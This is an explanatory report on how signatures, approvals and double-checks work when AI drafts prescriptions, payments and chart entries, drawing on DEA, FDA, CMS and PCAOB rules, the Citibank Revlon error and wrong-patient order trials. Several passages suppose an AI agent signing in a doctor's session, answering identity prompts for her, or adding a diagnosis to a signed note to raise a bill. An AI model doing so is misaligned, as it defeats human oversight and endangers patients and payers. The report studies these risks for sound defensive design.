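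Hospitals can avoid most of this by giving the AI its own login and, as with other orders, letting it create only drafts. The rules already require software that can restrict marking and signing to particular users, and an audit trail that records who created, changed, marked and signed each prescription. With separate logins, the audit trail would show the AI's draft under the AI's account. A token that requires a touch for each signature would add some protection if the AI still got into the surgeon's session.

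### "Review" as a declaration

DEA originally wanted some evidence that the doctor had read the prescription, so its 2008 proposal had doctors confirm, with a separate keystroke, that they "have reviewed all of the prescription information listed above". Everyone who commented on this statement opposed it. Many doctors called it unnecessary and demeaning, and commenters predicted that prescribers "would not read it, but would simply click it and move on". They also warned that each extra step would push some doctors back to paper.

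DEA dropped the keystroke and rewrote the statement to tell the doctor that completing the two factors legally signs the prescription, and that only she may do it. She doesn't have to respond to the statement, and it no longer includes the word "reviewed". She still has a duty to review, and DEA wrote that it would be irresponsible to sign without careful review, especially when someone else had entered the data. But the record of a signed prescription no longer contains even a claim that she reviewed it. If the commenters were right about the clicking, that claim was probably weak evidence.

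DEA did more to help doctors read what they sign when it limited each signature to one patient. Its proposal would have let a doctor sign for many patients at once, but state agencies, software companies and others objected. Some commenters feared that a prescriber wouldn't notice a forged prescription in a long list. DEA also turned down a request for a single box to approve everything on the screen, so the doctor still has to mark each prescription. Doctors can still mark and sign prescriptions without reading them, but they have less to read at each signing.

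The Food and Drug Administration took another approach to the signature itself. Part 11 of the same title, in which FDA sets out its requirements for electronic records and signatures, applies to records that its other regulations require, such as those kept by drug manufacturers. The factory that makes the lisinopril tablets might have an AI system draft a report on a batch that came out slightly overweight. When the quality manager signs the report, section 11.50 requires the record to show her name, the time and the meaning of her signature:

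```
Signed by   Dana Ruiz
Time        14 May 2026, 14:02
Meaning     Review
```

(The person and date are invented.) These details must also appear whenever someone displays or prints the report. FDA lists review, approval, responsibility and authorship only as examples of meanings, so the company could add "approval of AI draft". That would be more accurate than letting the manager sign as the author of a report she didn't write.

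The stated meaning of a signature shows what the signer was taking responsibility for. If a report names a worn machine part as the cause of a problem and the part turns out to be new, the signer can't easily say that she signed only to acknowledge receipt. Part 11 also requires written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their signatures.

But "Review" in that record is only what the manager declared, or what the software filled in for her. Part 11 requires the audit trail to record entries and actions that create, modify or delete records, and reading a report does none of these. A company could therefore comply fully without recording whether she scrolled past the first page or even opened the file. If she signs 30 reports before lunch, all 30 will be marked as reviewed, however closely she read them.

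Section 11.70 requires each signature to be linked to its record, so that nobody can remove the signature by ordinary means and attach it to a different record. Part 11 is less strict than the DEA rule about edits to the signed record itself, because it has no clause that cancels a record when its contents change. It relies on software that can detect altered records and on an audit trail that keeps earlier entries visible. A company that wants every edit to require a new signature has to build that rule into its own system.

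Part 11 is also less strict than the DEA rule for people who sign many records in a row. Without biometrics, a signature needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password. The manager must supply both for her first signature in a continuous session, but each later signature needs only one, as long as only she can use it. The DEA rule requires both factors again for each patient's prescriptions. After the manager's first signature, an agent in control of her session would need only her password to keep signing. FDA requires companies to set up signatures so that misuse takes at least two people working together. A password saved in the browser would defeat that requirement, since the agent could then sign without help.

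### Silence as a signature

Most hospital chart entries don't involve controlled drugs or FDA records. The main federal rule for these entries is 42 CFR 482.24, one of the conditions that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets for hospitals to take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. It requires whoever is responsible for providing or evaluating a service to date, time and "authenticate" the chart entry about it. To authenticate here means to sign for the entry, which is not what the word means in the payment rules.

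CMS's *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009), which guides hospital inspectors, requires hospitals to have a method that makes each author take "a specific action" to verify that an entry is hers or that she is responsible for it, and that it is accurate. This wording leaves room for a doctor to sign a note that an AI system wrote, as long as she takes responsibility for it and verifies that it is accurate.

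CMS then rules out *auto-authentication*, in which a doctor authenticates an entry that she can't review, for example because her dictation hasn't been typed yet or the computer can't display the entry. People also use the term for a system that counts a note as signed unless the doctor objects by a deadline, and CMS rejects that too.

A doctor who signs a note before it exists can't be confirming what the typist wrote, and the typist may hear "fifteen" as "fifty". CMS therefore wants a way to determine that the doctor authenticated the entry after someone created it.

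CMS does not separately explain why it refuses to count silence as approval, but the refusal follows from its requirement of a specific action. If a doctor does nothing before a seven-day deadline, she may have read the note and agreed with it, or she may have been on holiday. The record is the same in both cases, and the hospital would be presenting it as her confirmation that the note is accurate.

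AI systems make both shortcuts tempting again. A hospital might let doctors close a visit with one click while the AI is still writing the note, or set its software to sign any draft that nobody has touched for three days. Neither would count as authentication under the 2009 guidance. The hospital also has to show inspectors how it prevents changes to entries after authentication, so an AI that adds a diagnosis to a signed note to support a larger bill would cause a different problem.

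Inspectors check this by reviewing a sample of charts and asking the hospital to demonstrate its security features. They can see whether the doctor signed after the note was written, but not whether the doctor read it first. The guidance therefore excludes signatures from doctors who could not have read the entry, but accepts those from doctors who could have read it and didn't. For example, a click two seconds after the AI finishes a three-page note still counts as a specific action.

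Under the guidance, only the person whose signature a code represents may use it, and she may not delegate it to "another individual". An AI agent wouldn't be that person, so it may not use the code even if someone claimed, as with the DEA rule, that an agent isn't an individual.

Under the hospital rule, a signature on an order is less like an approval given before the change is committed. When a surgeon telephones the ward to order a drug, a nurse writes the order down and can give the drug before the surgeon signs anything. CMS once required a signature on such verbal orders within 48 hours. The Federal Register's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions* (2012) dropped that limit and left the timing to state law. It also permanently allowed another practitioner responsible for the patient to sign instead. That colleague can judge whether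 the order makes sense for the patient, but if she wasn't on the call, she can't know whether the nurse wrote down the dose the surgeon gave. If an AI system transcribes the call, she won't know whether it recorded the order correctly either.

A doctor can also sign many orders at once. Under the 2009 guidance, a doctor using a paper order set signs the last page and initials any changes, but does not have to initial every box she ticks. With an electronic order set, she signs the final order that results from her selections. If an AI system filled in a dozen boxes and presented the finished order for one signature, the hospital rule would not require her to mark each item separately, whereas the DEA rule does require this for controlled drugs.

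### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The core requirements have changed little. In eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, the text of section 11.50 on 5 June 2026 is the same as in the 2024 edition, and it includes "review" as a possible meaning of a signature.

The hospital rule, 42 CFR 482.24, has been under more pressure. In its payment proposal for fiscal 2026, CMS asked how it could reduce the burden of its regulations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes 2.4% bump to inpatient pay in fiscal 2026*, the web page for that request listed the conditions of participation, which include the hospital rule, as potential targets. The request did not itself change the rule, and Noridian's *Order Authentication Requirements*, a page the Medicare contractor updated in June 2025, still quotes the requirement to authenticate orders promptly.

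The status of the auto-authentication guidance is less certain. The federal health department lists CMS's 2009 document in its guidance repository, with a notice that such documents generally lack the force of law. RACmonitor's *Updates to CMS CoP Interpretive Guidelines*, an article about discharge planning, reports that CMS has since revised the inspectors' manual in release QSO-25-24. A hospital deciding how doctors should sign AI-written notes should check the current manual before relying on the 2009 wording.

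Part 1311 is still based on the interim rule from 2010. DEA reopened that rule for comments in 2020 and asked, among other things, whether doctors were using mobile phones as tokens, according to Biometric Update's *DEA reopens 2010 rule on e-prescriptions for controlled substances*. DEA amended Part 1311 in October 2025, but its *Controlled Substances Ordering System (CSOS) Modernization* (2025) covers ordering controlled drugs from suppliers, not signing prescriptions. The DEA list of new documents from May to 9 October 2026 contains no rule on how doctors sign electronic prescriptions.

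## Citibank's Revlon payment: three approvals of a wrong instruction

On 11 August 2020, Citibank sent a group of lenders roughly $900 million when it meant to send about $7.8 million. Three people had approved the payment, and the software carried out the instruction as approved. No AI was involved, but reviewers would face the same problem if an AI system filled in the same screen, because the screen did little to show them what the instruction would do.

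### One field out of three

According to the Second Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), Citibank was the administrative agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It collected principal and interest from Revlon and passed them on to the lenders. On the day of the mistaken payment, it owed them only interest. That interest was due early because some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for part of a new one. Revlon didn't have to repay the principal until 2023.

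Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case in New York, found that the easiest and perhaps only way to make the payment in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal to an internal Citibank account, called a wash account, so that it would not leave the bank. The manual told them to set the PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND fields to that account, but they set only PRINCIPAL.

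The law firm Lowenstein describes a screenshot from Furman's opinion in which the user clearly directs "PRINCIPAL" to an internal general ledger account. Anyone who checked the screen to see where the principal was going would have seen what appeared to be the correct destination.

Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" approval, after the three pairs of eyes. The maker and the checker both worked for Wipro, a contractor in India, and a senior Citibank manager in the United States gave the final approval. All three believed that setting the one field was enough, and the manager wrote in his approval email, "Principal is going to wash."

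Flexcube also displayed the warning "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank," with a prompt to continue that did not show the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, "yes" was a reasonable answer. A correct payment would presumably have triggered the same warning, in which case seeing it could not help anyone tell whether this payment was wrong.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), while fund managers acting for the others kept more than $500 million. In February 2021, Furman ruled that they could keep it, under a New York doctrine that lets creditors keep a mistaken payment of money they are owed if they had no notice of the mistake. In September 2022, the Second Circuit vacated his judgment, because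 the principal was not yet due and the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked about the payment.

### The same payment with an approval token

An approval token would not have stopped Citibank's payment. The software carried out the same settings that the manager had approved, so the token would have passed every check when the payment was committed.

The three men also appear to have read the entry, since the manager's email mentions the principal, which was the detail that mattered. They misunderstood what they read, so a longer pause before the button became active, or a checkbox confirming that they had reviewed the payment, would probably have changed nothing.

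A token could have proved afterwards which settings the manager had accepted. This would help in a dispute over whether the software or the staff made the mistake, but it would not recover the $900 million.

### Two previews

The sketch below shows the payment as field values. It leaves out most of the real screen.

```
Loan          Revlon term loan, full repayment
PRINCIPAL     internal account
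FRONT         default
FUND          default
```

A *preview of consequences* shows what the payment would do. Citibank's staff had nothing like this sketch, in which the amounts are rounded:

```
Leaves the bank         about $900 million
   interest             about $7.8 million
   principal            about $890 million
Stays in the bank       nothing
Received from Revlon    about $7.8 million
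```

The first preview has display integrity because its field values are accurate, but a reader must know the rule about the three fields to work out the outcome from them. The second preview applies the rule for her, so even someone who has never heard of FRONT can see that $900 million is a strange amount of interest.

The program has to calculate the consequences from the outgoing payment messages, not from the form. If a programmer had shared the staff's belief about the PRINCIPAL field, a preview calculated from the form would have shown $7.8 million leaving, which would have been worse than no preview because it would have confirmed the mistake. A safer program processes the payment as usual but holds the outgoing messages in a queue and displays the total amount they would send. The approver then signs a hash of those messages, and the program releases only the messages that match.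 A manager who approved $7.8 million could not then have released $900 million.

EffectMatch, which compares the approved changes with the actual ones before making them final, also depends on what people approve. If the approved changes show $7.8 million leaving the bank, the program can detect the other $890 million. If they show only that PRINCIPAL points to an internal account, the program will find no mismatch, because PRINCIPAL did point to one.

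Europe's dynamic linking rules already give payers a simple preview of a payment's consequences by showing them the amount and the payee. But these rules protect customers who pay online, and Citibank's staff were working in the bank's own loan system.

Even a correct total helps only if the reader knows what it should be. Citibank could have compared the total with the amount Revlon had sent, which did not include the principal. The extra money was the bank's own. Software could therefore have stopped any payment on the loan that exceeded what the borrower had sent. Banks sometimes advance money for a borrower, so someone would need the power to override that rule, preferably after seeing both amounts.

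Consequences are also harder to define in a hospital. If a draft sets lisinopril at 20 mg twice a day, the software can safely add "40 mg a day, starting tonight" because that is arithmetic. "Potassium may rise" is a prediction about a particular patient and may be wrong. If a preview shows the two on adjacent lines, the prediction could look as reliable as the calculated dose.

### Maker-checker and shared mistakes

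Maker-checker rules make fraud harder, because a dishonest employee who enters a payment to himself needs a second person to approve it. They also give that person a chance to catch honest mistakes.

A shared screen doesn't matter much for the first purpose. A dishonest maker still needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. For honest mistakes, the benefit depends on whether the checker can be right when the maker is wrong. Suppose that each reviewer misses one error in ten, for unrelated reasons such as fatigue or a phone call. Suppose also that the screen hides a share *s* of all errors from everyone. If *m* is the chance that one reviewer misses a visible error and *k* is the number of reviewers, then:

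```
P(everyone misses the error) = s + (1 − s) × m^k
```

| Reviewers | No errors hidden by the screen | 5% of errors hidden by the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

The rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If the screen hides no errors, each added reviewer catches nine-tenths of the errors the others missed. If it hides 5% of them, the third reviewer lowers the miss rate by less than one percentage point, and no number of reviewers can bring it below 5%. The Revlon error was hidden in this sense, because all three people held the same false belief and nothing on the screen corrected it. The formula also ignores the possibility that reviewers may check less carefully because they know somebody else is checking.

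An AI that drafts a payment can pass its mistake on to every reviewer. If it fills in the fields incorrectly and writes "The principal will go to the internal account" at the top of the approval request, every reviewer starts from that false summary. If the bank adds a third approver, that person reads the same summary.

The checker needs information that doesn't come from the maker. She could receive Revlon's interest notice and a blank box, work out how much should leave the bank, and type the amount before seeing the draft. The software would then compare her figure with the outgoing messages. Hospitals have a related practice, independent double-checking, for some high-risk drugs. Working out the amount takes the checker longer than pressing "Approve", so a bank might require it only for payments above a certain size or those that use an unusual workaround, and either rule would have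 covered the Revlon payment.

### The $81 trillion credit

Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, made another mistake in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times disclosed the error in February 2025. According to the account relayed by Fortune (2025), a payments employee missed the error, and so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the credit was posted. The bank reversed the credit several hours later.

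No money left the bank. According to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, Citigroup reported the "near miss" to the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the two main federal regulators of large US banks. ThinkAdvisor (2025), citing the same newspaper, reported that the bank had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year.

The Revlon screen required specialist knowledge to interpret, but anyone could see that $81 trillion was wrong. The amount was presumably on the checker's screen, and if so, maker-checker failed here for a simpler reason than a confusing screen. A preview of the consequences might not have helped, because the amount was already obviously wrong when entered. A software limit would have been more reliable. According to Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*,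 Citigroup called the mistake an inputting error and told reporters that a payment of that size could not have gone through. The bank may therefore have had a limit on money leaving it, but that limit didn't stop the internal credit.

The person who caught the error was looking at account balances, which show the results of transactions. This is some support for checking results as well as instructions, but it is only one case, and the error was unusually easy to spot. A mistaken credit of $2,800 instead of $280 would hardly have changed the bank's balances.

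### What auditors want besides a signature

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit US public companies. Those auditors often rely on *management review controls*, in which a manager compares recorded amounts with what she expected and investigates large differences. The usual evidence of her review is her signature on a report. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) states that verifying the sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness".

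PCAOB staff wrote the alert after inspecting auditors' work. In 46 of the 309 audits (15%) covered by the 2010 inspections, the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's internal controls. One failing that inspectors often cited was too little testing of management reviews.

An auditor testing whether a review works first looks at its precision, meaning its ability to catch an error large enough to matter. A review of revenue by location is usually more precise than one of total revenue, because an error in one branch can go unnoticed in the total. The threshold for investigation also matters, since a manager who investigates only differences above $1 million won't find a misdirected payment of $4,800, however carefully she reads.

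The alert gives the example of a company with four branches. Each month, the branch controllers compare expenses with last year's figures and the forecast, investigate differences above a set threshold, and discuss the results with the chief financial officer. The auditor assesses whether those comparisons and thresholds could reveal a serious error and whether the people making the comparisons are competent. For selected months, she repeats a controller's analysis using the same information and compares her findings with his. She also observes some of the meetings or reads their summaries, and checks whether anyone corrected the problems found.

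The auditor must test both the reviewer's work and the information the reviewer relies on. If software produces the expense report, the review is reliable only if the report is accurate and complete. A controller can examine every line and still miss an account that the software left out.

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the binding standard for these audits, ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The right-hand column of the table is a reconstruction of how each would apply to the Revlon approval, not a record of tests an auditor performed.

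| Test, weakest first | What the auditor does | Likely result at Citibank |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the checker how he checks a payment | He says that he confirms the principal is going to the internal account |
| Observation | Watches him check one | He does confirm it |
| Inspection | Reads the records of past checks | She finds the manager's email about the principal |
| Re-performance | Repeats the check herself | She finds the error if she uses the manual or traces the outgoing payments |

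The last row has a condition because an auditor who repeated the check on the same screen, with the same belief about the fields, would have made the same mistake. Re-performance is strong evidence only if the auditor checks against a source other than the reviewer's screen.

Under AS 2201, the auditor also can't conclude that a control works just from finding no errors in the accounts. PCAOB staff point out that there may have been no errors to catch. The severity of a weakness depends on what could reasonably have happened, not on whether it did, so the reversal of the $81 trillion credit doesn't excuse the two failed checks. The balance check might count as a compensating control, but only if it was precise enough to catch smaller errors that still mattered.

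These rules are about reliable financial statements, and the alert's examples are reviews of monthly totals. Extending the alert's warning about signatures to a single payment or a doctor's order seems fair, because a signature on one payment shows no more about the signer's reasoning than a signature on a monthly report.

### Entries prepared by AI

The most detailed recent guidance on AI in accounting comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body whose internal control framework many US companies use. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to treat AI outputs as "claims requiring validation". It covers AI that processes transactions and reconciles accounts, and warns that automation can multiply a small error across many entries.

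According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, a person should oversee AI output that could affect material amounts in the accounts. The company should keep evidence to support the output and log the model and its version, the prompts, the main inputs and outputs, and the approvals. UWCISA (2026), a research centre at the University of Waterloo, reports that the review in the COSO guidance ranges from redoing the AI's work in full where the risk is high to checking a sample where it is lower.

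Emett and colleagues also suggest comparing the outputs of independent AI models, which could catch a misread invoice. But if two models were given the Revlon screen without the manual, both might well give the same wrong answer, that the principal was staying in the bank, and the match would look like confirmation.

COSO's advice is not law. KPMG (2026) distinguishes it from COSO's formal frameworks, which set authoritative expectations. Ho reports in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, did not plan prescriptive rules for AI in financial reporting for the time being, though its accounting staff might issue reminders. CalCPA, California's society of accountants, says the main AI proposals put to the PCAOB are not yet binding. It also reports that the AI problems in recent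 PCAOB inspections were mostly in auditors' own testing of journal entries, where firms used AI to find anomalies without documenting how they had calibrated it.

The PCAOB may still act. In June 2026 it asked the public for the first time what its future standards and research should cover, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). Audit firms want guidance on AI, and Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reports that the Federal Housing Finance Agency urged the board to examine management review more closely. The amendments to AS 2201 that take effect on 15 December 2026 change a paragraph on planning and add one at the end, but they don't change the paragraphs on testing controls.

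For now, the older rules apply to AI-prepared entries, but AI weakens one kind of evidence they rely on. Until now, an auditor who read "Utilities rose 14% because of the cold January" had some reason to think a manager had looked into the increase, because writing the explanation took work. An AI system can now write an explanation for every difference in the report before the manager opens it. The file looks more thorough but may contain less evidence that a person investigated anything. A company can preserve some of that evidence by recording who wrote each explanation and what the manager changed.

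Re-performance is still useful, but it takes a lot of work, and an auditor who redoes a few entries at random will usually miss a rare error. She can improve her chances by choosing entries with large amounts, new payees or unusual account settings. At Citibank, a rule that selected interest payments entered as full repayments would have led her to the kind of transaction that went wrong.

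## Wrong-patient orders: a confirming click against re-entering the patient's identity

A doctor can approve a sensible order in the wrong patient's chart. Suppose she decides to raise Maria Garcia's lisinopril, takes a phone call about another patient, opens his chart to answer a question, and then orders the higher dose without noticing that his chart is still on the screen. The preview is accurate, and an approval token would prove that she approved the change for him. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a fatal mix-up in which a team did not resuscitate a patient in cardiac arrest because somebody had opened the record of another patient, who had a "do not resuscitate" order.

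In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) report a randomised trial of two prompts designed to prevent such orders. Clinicians clicked to confirm the patient's identity in one and typed it in the other. The trial predates AI drafting, so the clinicians wrote the orders themselves, but the designer of an approval screen has the same choice of prompts.

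### Counting orders in the wrong chart

To compare the prompts, the researchers needed a way to count mistakes that clinicians seldom report. They searched the hospitals' records for *retract-and-reorder events*, which look like this (the times are invented):

```
10:00   Doctor orders a drug for patient A
10:04   She cancels it                      within 10 minutes
10:06   She orders it for patient B         within the next 10 minutes
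```

The researchers then telephoned clinicians soon after such events to ask what had happened. Of 223 events, 170 (76.2%, 95% confidence interval 70.6% to 81.9%) were orders for the wrong patient, and the rest were false alarms. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, give the example of a doctor who cancels a duplicate order and then happens to order the same thing for another patient.

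The calls also showed that interruptions accounted for 80.6% of the mistakes. Clicking the neighbouring name in a patient list, the cause identified in earlier surveys and focus groups, accounted for only 10.6%.

Using this measure, Adelman and colleagues estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or about 14 a day. These made up 58 of every 100,000 orders and affected one in 37 admitted patients, according to *Recycling an Old Column* (2012), a newsletter from the consulting firm Patient Safety Solutions.

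The measure counts a mistake only if the clinician notices it and cancels the order herself. Spector and colleagues defend counting near misses because they have the same causes as the errors that reach patients and are up to 100 times as common, which gives a trial enough events to analyse. Their argument seems reasonable for mistakes caused by interruptions, but is less certain for two patients with similar names, where the doctor may stay confused for hours. A prompt could also lower the count by making clinicians less inclined to recheck their orders afterwards. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the measure can't distinguish it from a real improvement.

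### A click, re-entry and no prompt

From December 2010 to June 2011, the researchers randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) reports 3,281,544 orders, or between three and four per session. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes what each group saw when they opened the order screen.

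| Group | Before ordering | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Events for every 100 without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No prompt | 1 | 100 |
| Click | A box shows the patient's name, gender and age, and the clinician clicks once | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) | About 84 |
| Re-entry | The clinician types the patient's initials, gender and age | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.71) | About 60 |

Because the events are rare, an odds ratio of 0.60 means roughly 40% fewer of them. The intervals for the two prompts don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

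The real effects may have been larger, since no identity prompt can prevent a false alarm. If 24 of the events in each row of the last column were false alarms, re-entering the patient's identity cut real mistakes from 76 to 36 (about 53%), and the confirming click cut them from 76 to 60 (about 21%).

Re-entering the patient's identity added 6.6 seconds to each session. Over 100,000 orders, or about 27,500 sessions, that adds up to about 50 hours of typing. At the 2009 error rate, it would prevent about 23 wrong-patient orders, one for roughly every two hours of clinicians' time, and clinicians would have caught most of those errors anyway. If a confirming click takes one second, it would use only about 50 minutes for each order prevented, but it would leave more than four-fifths of wrong-patient orders in place.

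### Why typing works better

Clinicians choose the right patient more than 99.9% of the time, according to *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*. The answer to "Is this the right patient?" is therefore almost always yes, and a doctor soon learns to confirm without reading the name. The answer to "What are this patient's initials, gender and age?" changes with every patient. If a doctor who mistakenly thinks she is in Maria Garcia's chart types Garcia's details from memory, the software rejects them. If she copies the details from the screen instead, she has to look at the information that would show her the mistake.

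That explanation fits the result, but re-entry also slows the doctor down, and the trial doesn't separate the effect of typing from the effect of the delay. Green and colleagues tested a delay without typing in five New York emergency departments, where prescribers had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. NEJM Journal Watch reports that orders for the wrong patient fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, a 30% reduction. The study compared periods before and after the change instead of randomising clinicians, so its 30% isn't strictly comparable with the 16% for Adelman's click, but it suggests that some of the benefit comes from the delay.

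*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports a similar result. An emergency department in the Bronx made prescribers enter the patient's initials and year of birth, and near misses fell by 35% in eight weeks. Clinicians sometimes noticed they were in the wrong chart before they typed anything.

A confirming click can also work better than it did in Adelman's trial. Patient Safety Solutions cites work by Wilcox and colleagues in which a box showing the patient's name and record number, with a "yes" to click, cut notes written in the wrong chart by 40%. Doctors may pay more attention to the box when they are about to write a long note than when they are ordering one of many blood tests.

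### Attention to one field

A correct re-entry is some evidence that the doctor attended to the patient's identity, and better evidence than a click. But the details she typed may not be enough to identify the patient. Two 62-year-old women named Maria Garcia would both be "MG, female, 62". Krummrey, Sauter and Hautz (2024), in *Risk factors for wrong-patient medication orders in the emergency department*, found that mix-ups were more likely between patients of the same sex, whom the gender field can't tell apart. Newborn twins are even harder to distinguish because they share a birthday and often a surname. In six neonatal intensive care units, *Risk of wrong-patient orders among multiple vs singleton births* reported 66.0 events per 100,000 orders among twins and other multiples, compared with 41.7 among single babies.

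Re-entering the patient's identity also doesn't catch dose errors. A doctor can type "MG, female, 62" correctly and still order ten times the right dose. In one large health system in 2018, Spector and colleagues found 5,764 medication orders that clinicians had quickly withdrawn and placed for another patient, and 20,153 that they had withdrawn and placed again for the same patient at a different dose.

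A question about one field sometimes exposes a mistake in another. Lambert (2022) reports on alerts that asked doctors for a drug's indication, the condition it is supposed to treat. Withdrawn orders for the wrong drug became rarer, while the rate for the wrong patient did not change. However, orders that doctors abandoned partway and then placed for a different patient rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000. A doctor who has to say why a patient needs insulin may realise that the patient isn't diabetic. A prompt can work by making people think about the case, so the choice of question matters.

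### Typing the dose or the account number

An approval screen could require the doctor to type the new lisinopril dose before approving the change. If the preview above the box shows "10 mg → 20 mg", she can copy "20" without considering whether it is right for the patient. Copying would help if she had misread or skipped the number, but it wouldn't help much if the AI had misheard her and drafted 40 mg, since she would probably copy "40" just as easily.

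The software can get more from the same few keystrokes by asking before it shows the draft, as Citibank could have done with its checker:

```
Maria Garcia, lisinopril, now 10 mg once a day
New daily dose you intend:   [ 20 ] mg

AI draft:   40 mg once a day
These do not match.
```

This method catches a draft that differs from what the doctor intended, but not a dose that the doctor and the AI both got wrong, such as one based on Monday's kidney result. It also suits only edits she already intends to make. If the AI noticed the high readings and proposed the change on its own, she may have no figure in mind until she sees the draft.

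Having the clerk type the last four digits of the supplier's new bank account from the letter would catch most of the AI's misreadings. It would not catch a forged letter, and it would add a falsely reassuring log entry showing that the clerk typed the forger's number herself. She should instead phone the supplier to check and type the number they read out, and the software should hide the draft until she has finished.

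### When the second person hears the answer first

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it. In an *independent* double-check, the second nurse works out the drug, dose and patient herself, and the two compare results. In a *primed* one, she hears the answer first and is asked to confirm it, for example "This is 5 mg of morphine for bed four, isn't it?"

Patient Safety Solutions cites a calculation by ISMP Canada, a medication safety organisation, in which a second independent check reduces the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. The calculation assumes that the two nurses' mistakes are unrelated, an assumption that failed when three people approved Citibank's Revlon payment.

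For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) had observers follow 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. Patient Safety Solutions explains that for each dose the observers recorded whether the second nurse had checked independently or been primed by the first. The nurses nearly always did the required double-checks, but rarely did them independently. Errors were no fewer and no less serious with primed checks than when one nurse checked alone. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

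Westbrook and colleagues found that errors were less common and less serious when nurses did a double-check that the hospital didn't require. This may be because nurses who choose to ask for help are more careful generally, or have doubts about that particular dose. The study was observational, so it can't establish the cause. It does show that nurses can comply almost perfectly with a double-checking rule without any measurable benefit.

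Independent checks do not always work either. In a randomised simulation, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection* (2026), they helped experienced nurses find more errors but did not help those early in their careers, and took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs. The researchers warn of social loafing, in which each person makes less effort because somebody else is checking too. A review of earlier studies, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence to say that two nurses do better than one. Only three of the studies it covered reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

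An AI-drafted preview primes its reader in much the same way. A doctor who sees "Lisinopril 10 mg → 20 mg, approve?" is given the answer and only has to agree. Westbrook's result doesn't transfer directly from nurses checking a syringe to doctors reading a screen, but it adds to the doubts about a second approver who sees the same preview. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, points out that a documented double-check may not have been independent and attentive.

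### When software fills in the answer

This assumes that a person does the typing. In the trial, the patient's initials, gender and age were in the chart, so any program that can read the chart can supply them. An AI agent operating the doctor's screen could answer the prompt in a fraction of a second, and more reliably than the doctor. A browser that remembers form entries could also fill in the clerk's four digits. In either case, the log would show a correct re-entry even though no person had typed it.

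A doctor who types patients' initials 80 times a day will be glad of a tool that fills them in for her. *Workarounds Overriding Safety* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2016) describes healthcare workers defeating barcode checks on medicines with workarounds that make the job faster or easier. Once the tool fills in the initials, the doctor only has to press a button, so re-entry will probably work no better than a confirming click.

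Blocking paste and autofill helps stop a browser from filling in the answer, but an agent that controls the keyboard can still type it. Moving the prompt to a phone that the agent can't reach is a stronger protection. A question whose answer isn't in the system also works, at least until somebody records the answer there. This is another advantage of phoning the supplier. For the lisinopril dose, the software has to ask the doctor before it shows the draft, and the agent must not be able to read the draft and answer for her. Even then, she could ask an AI assistant what to type.

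### Alerts that people override

Prompts compete for doctors' attention with the other boxes in hospital software, many of which are alerts about allergies, interactions or doses that doctors can override. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and cites rates from 40% to more than 80% in earlier studies. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that the rate for medication alerts in general can exceed 90%, and that false alarms can turn overriding into a habit, so that doctors miss the alerts that matter.

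Overriding an alert is often the right decision. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 382 alerts against patients' records and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant, so a doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been right more than 90% of the time. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts may well be higher overall.

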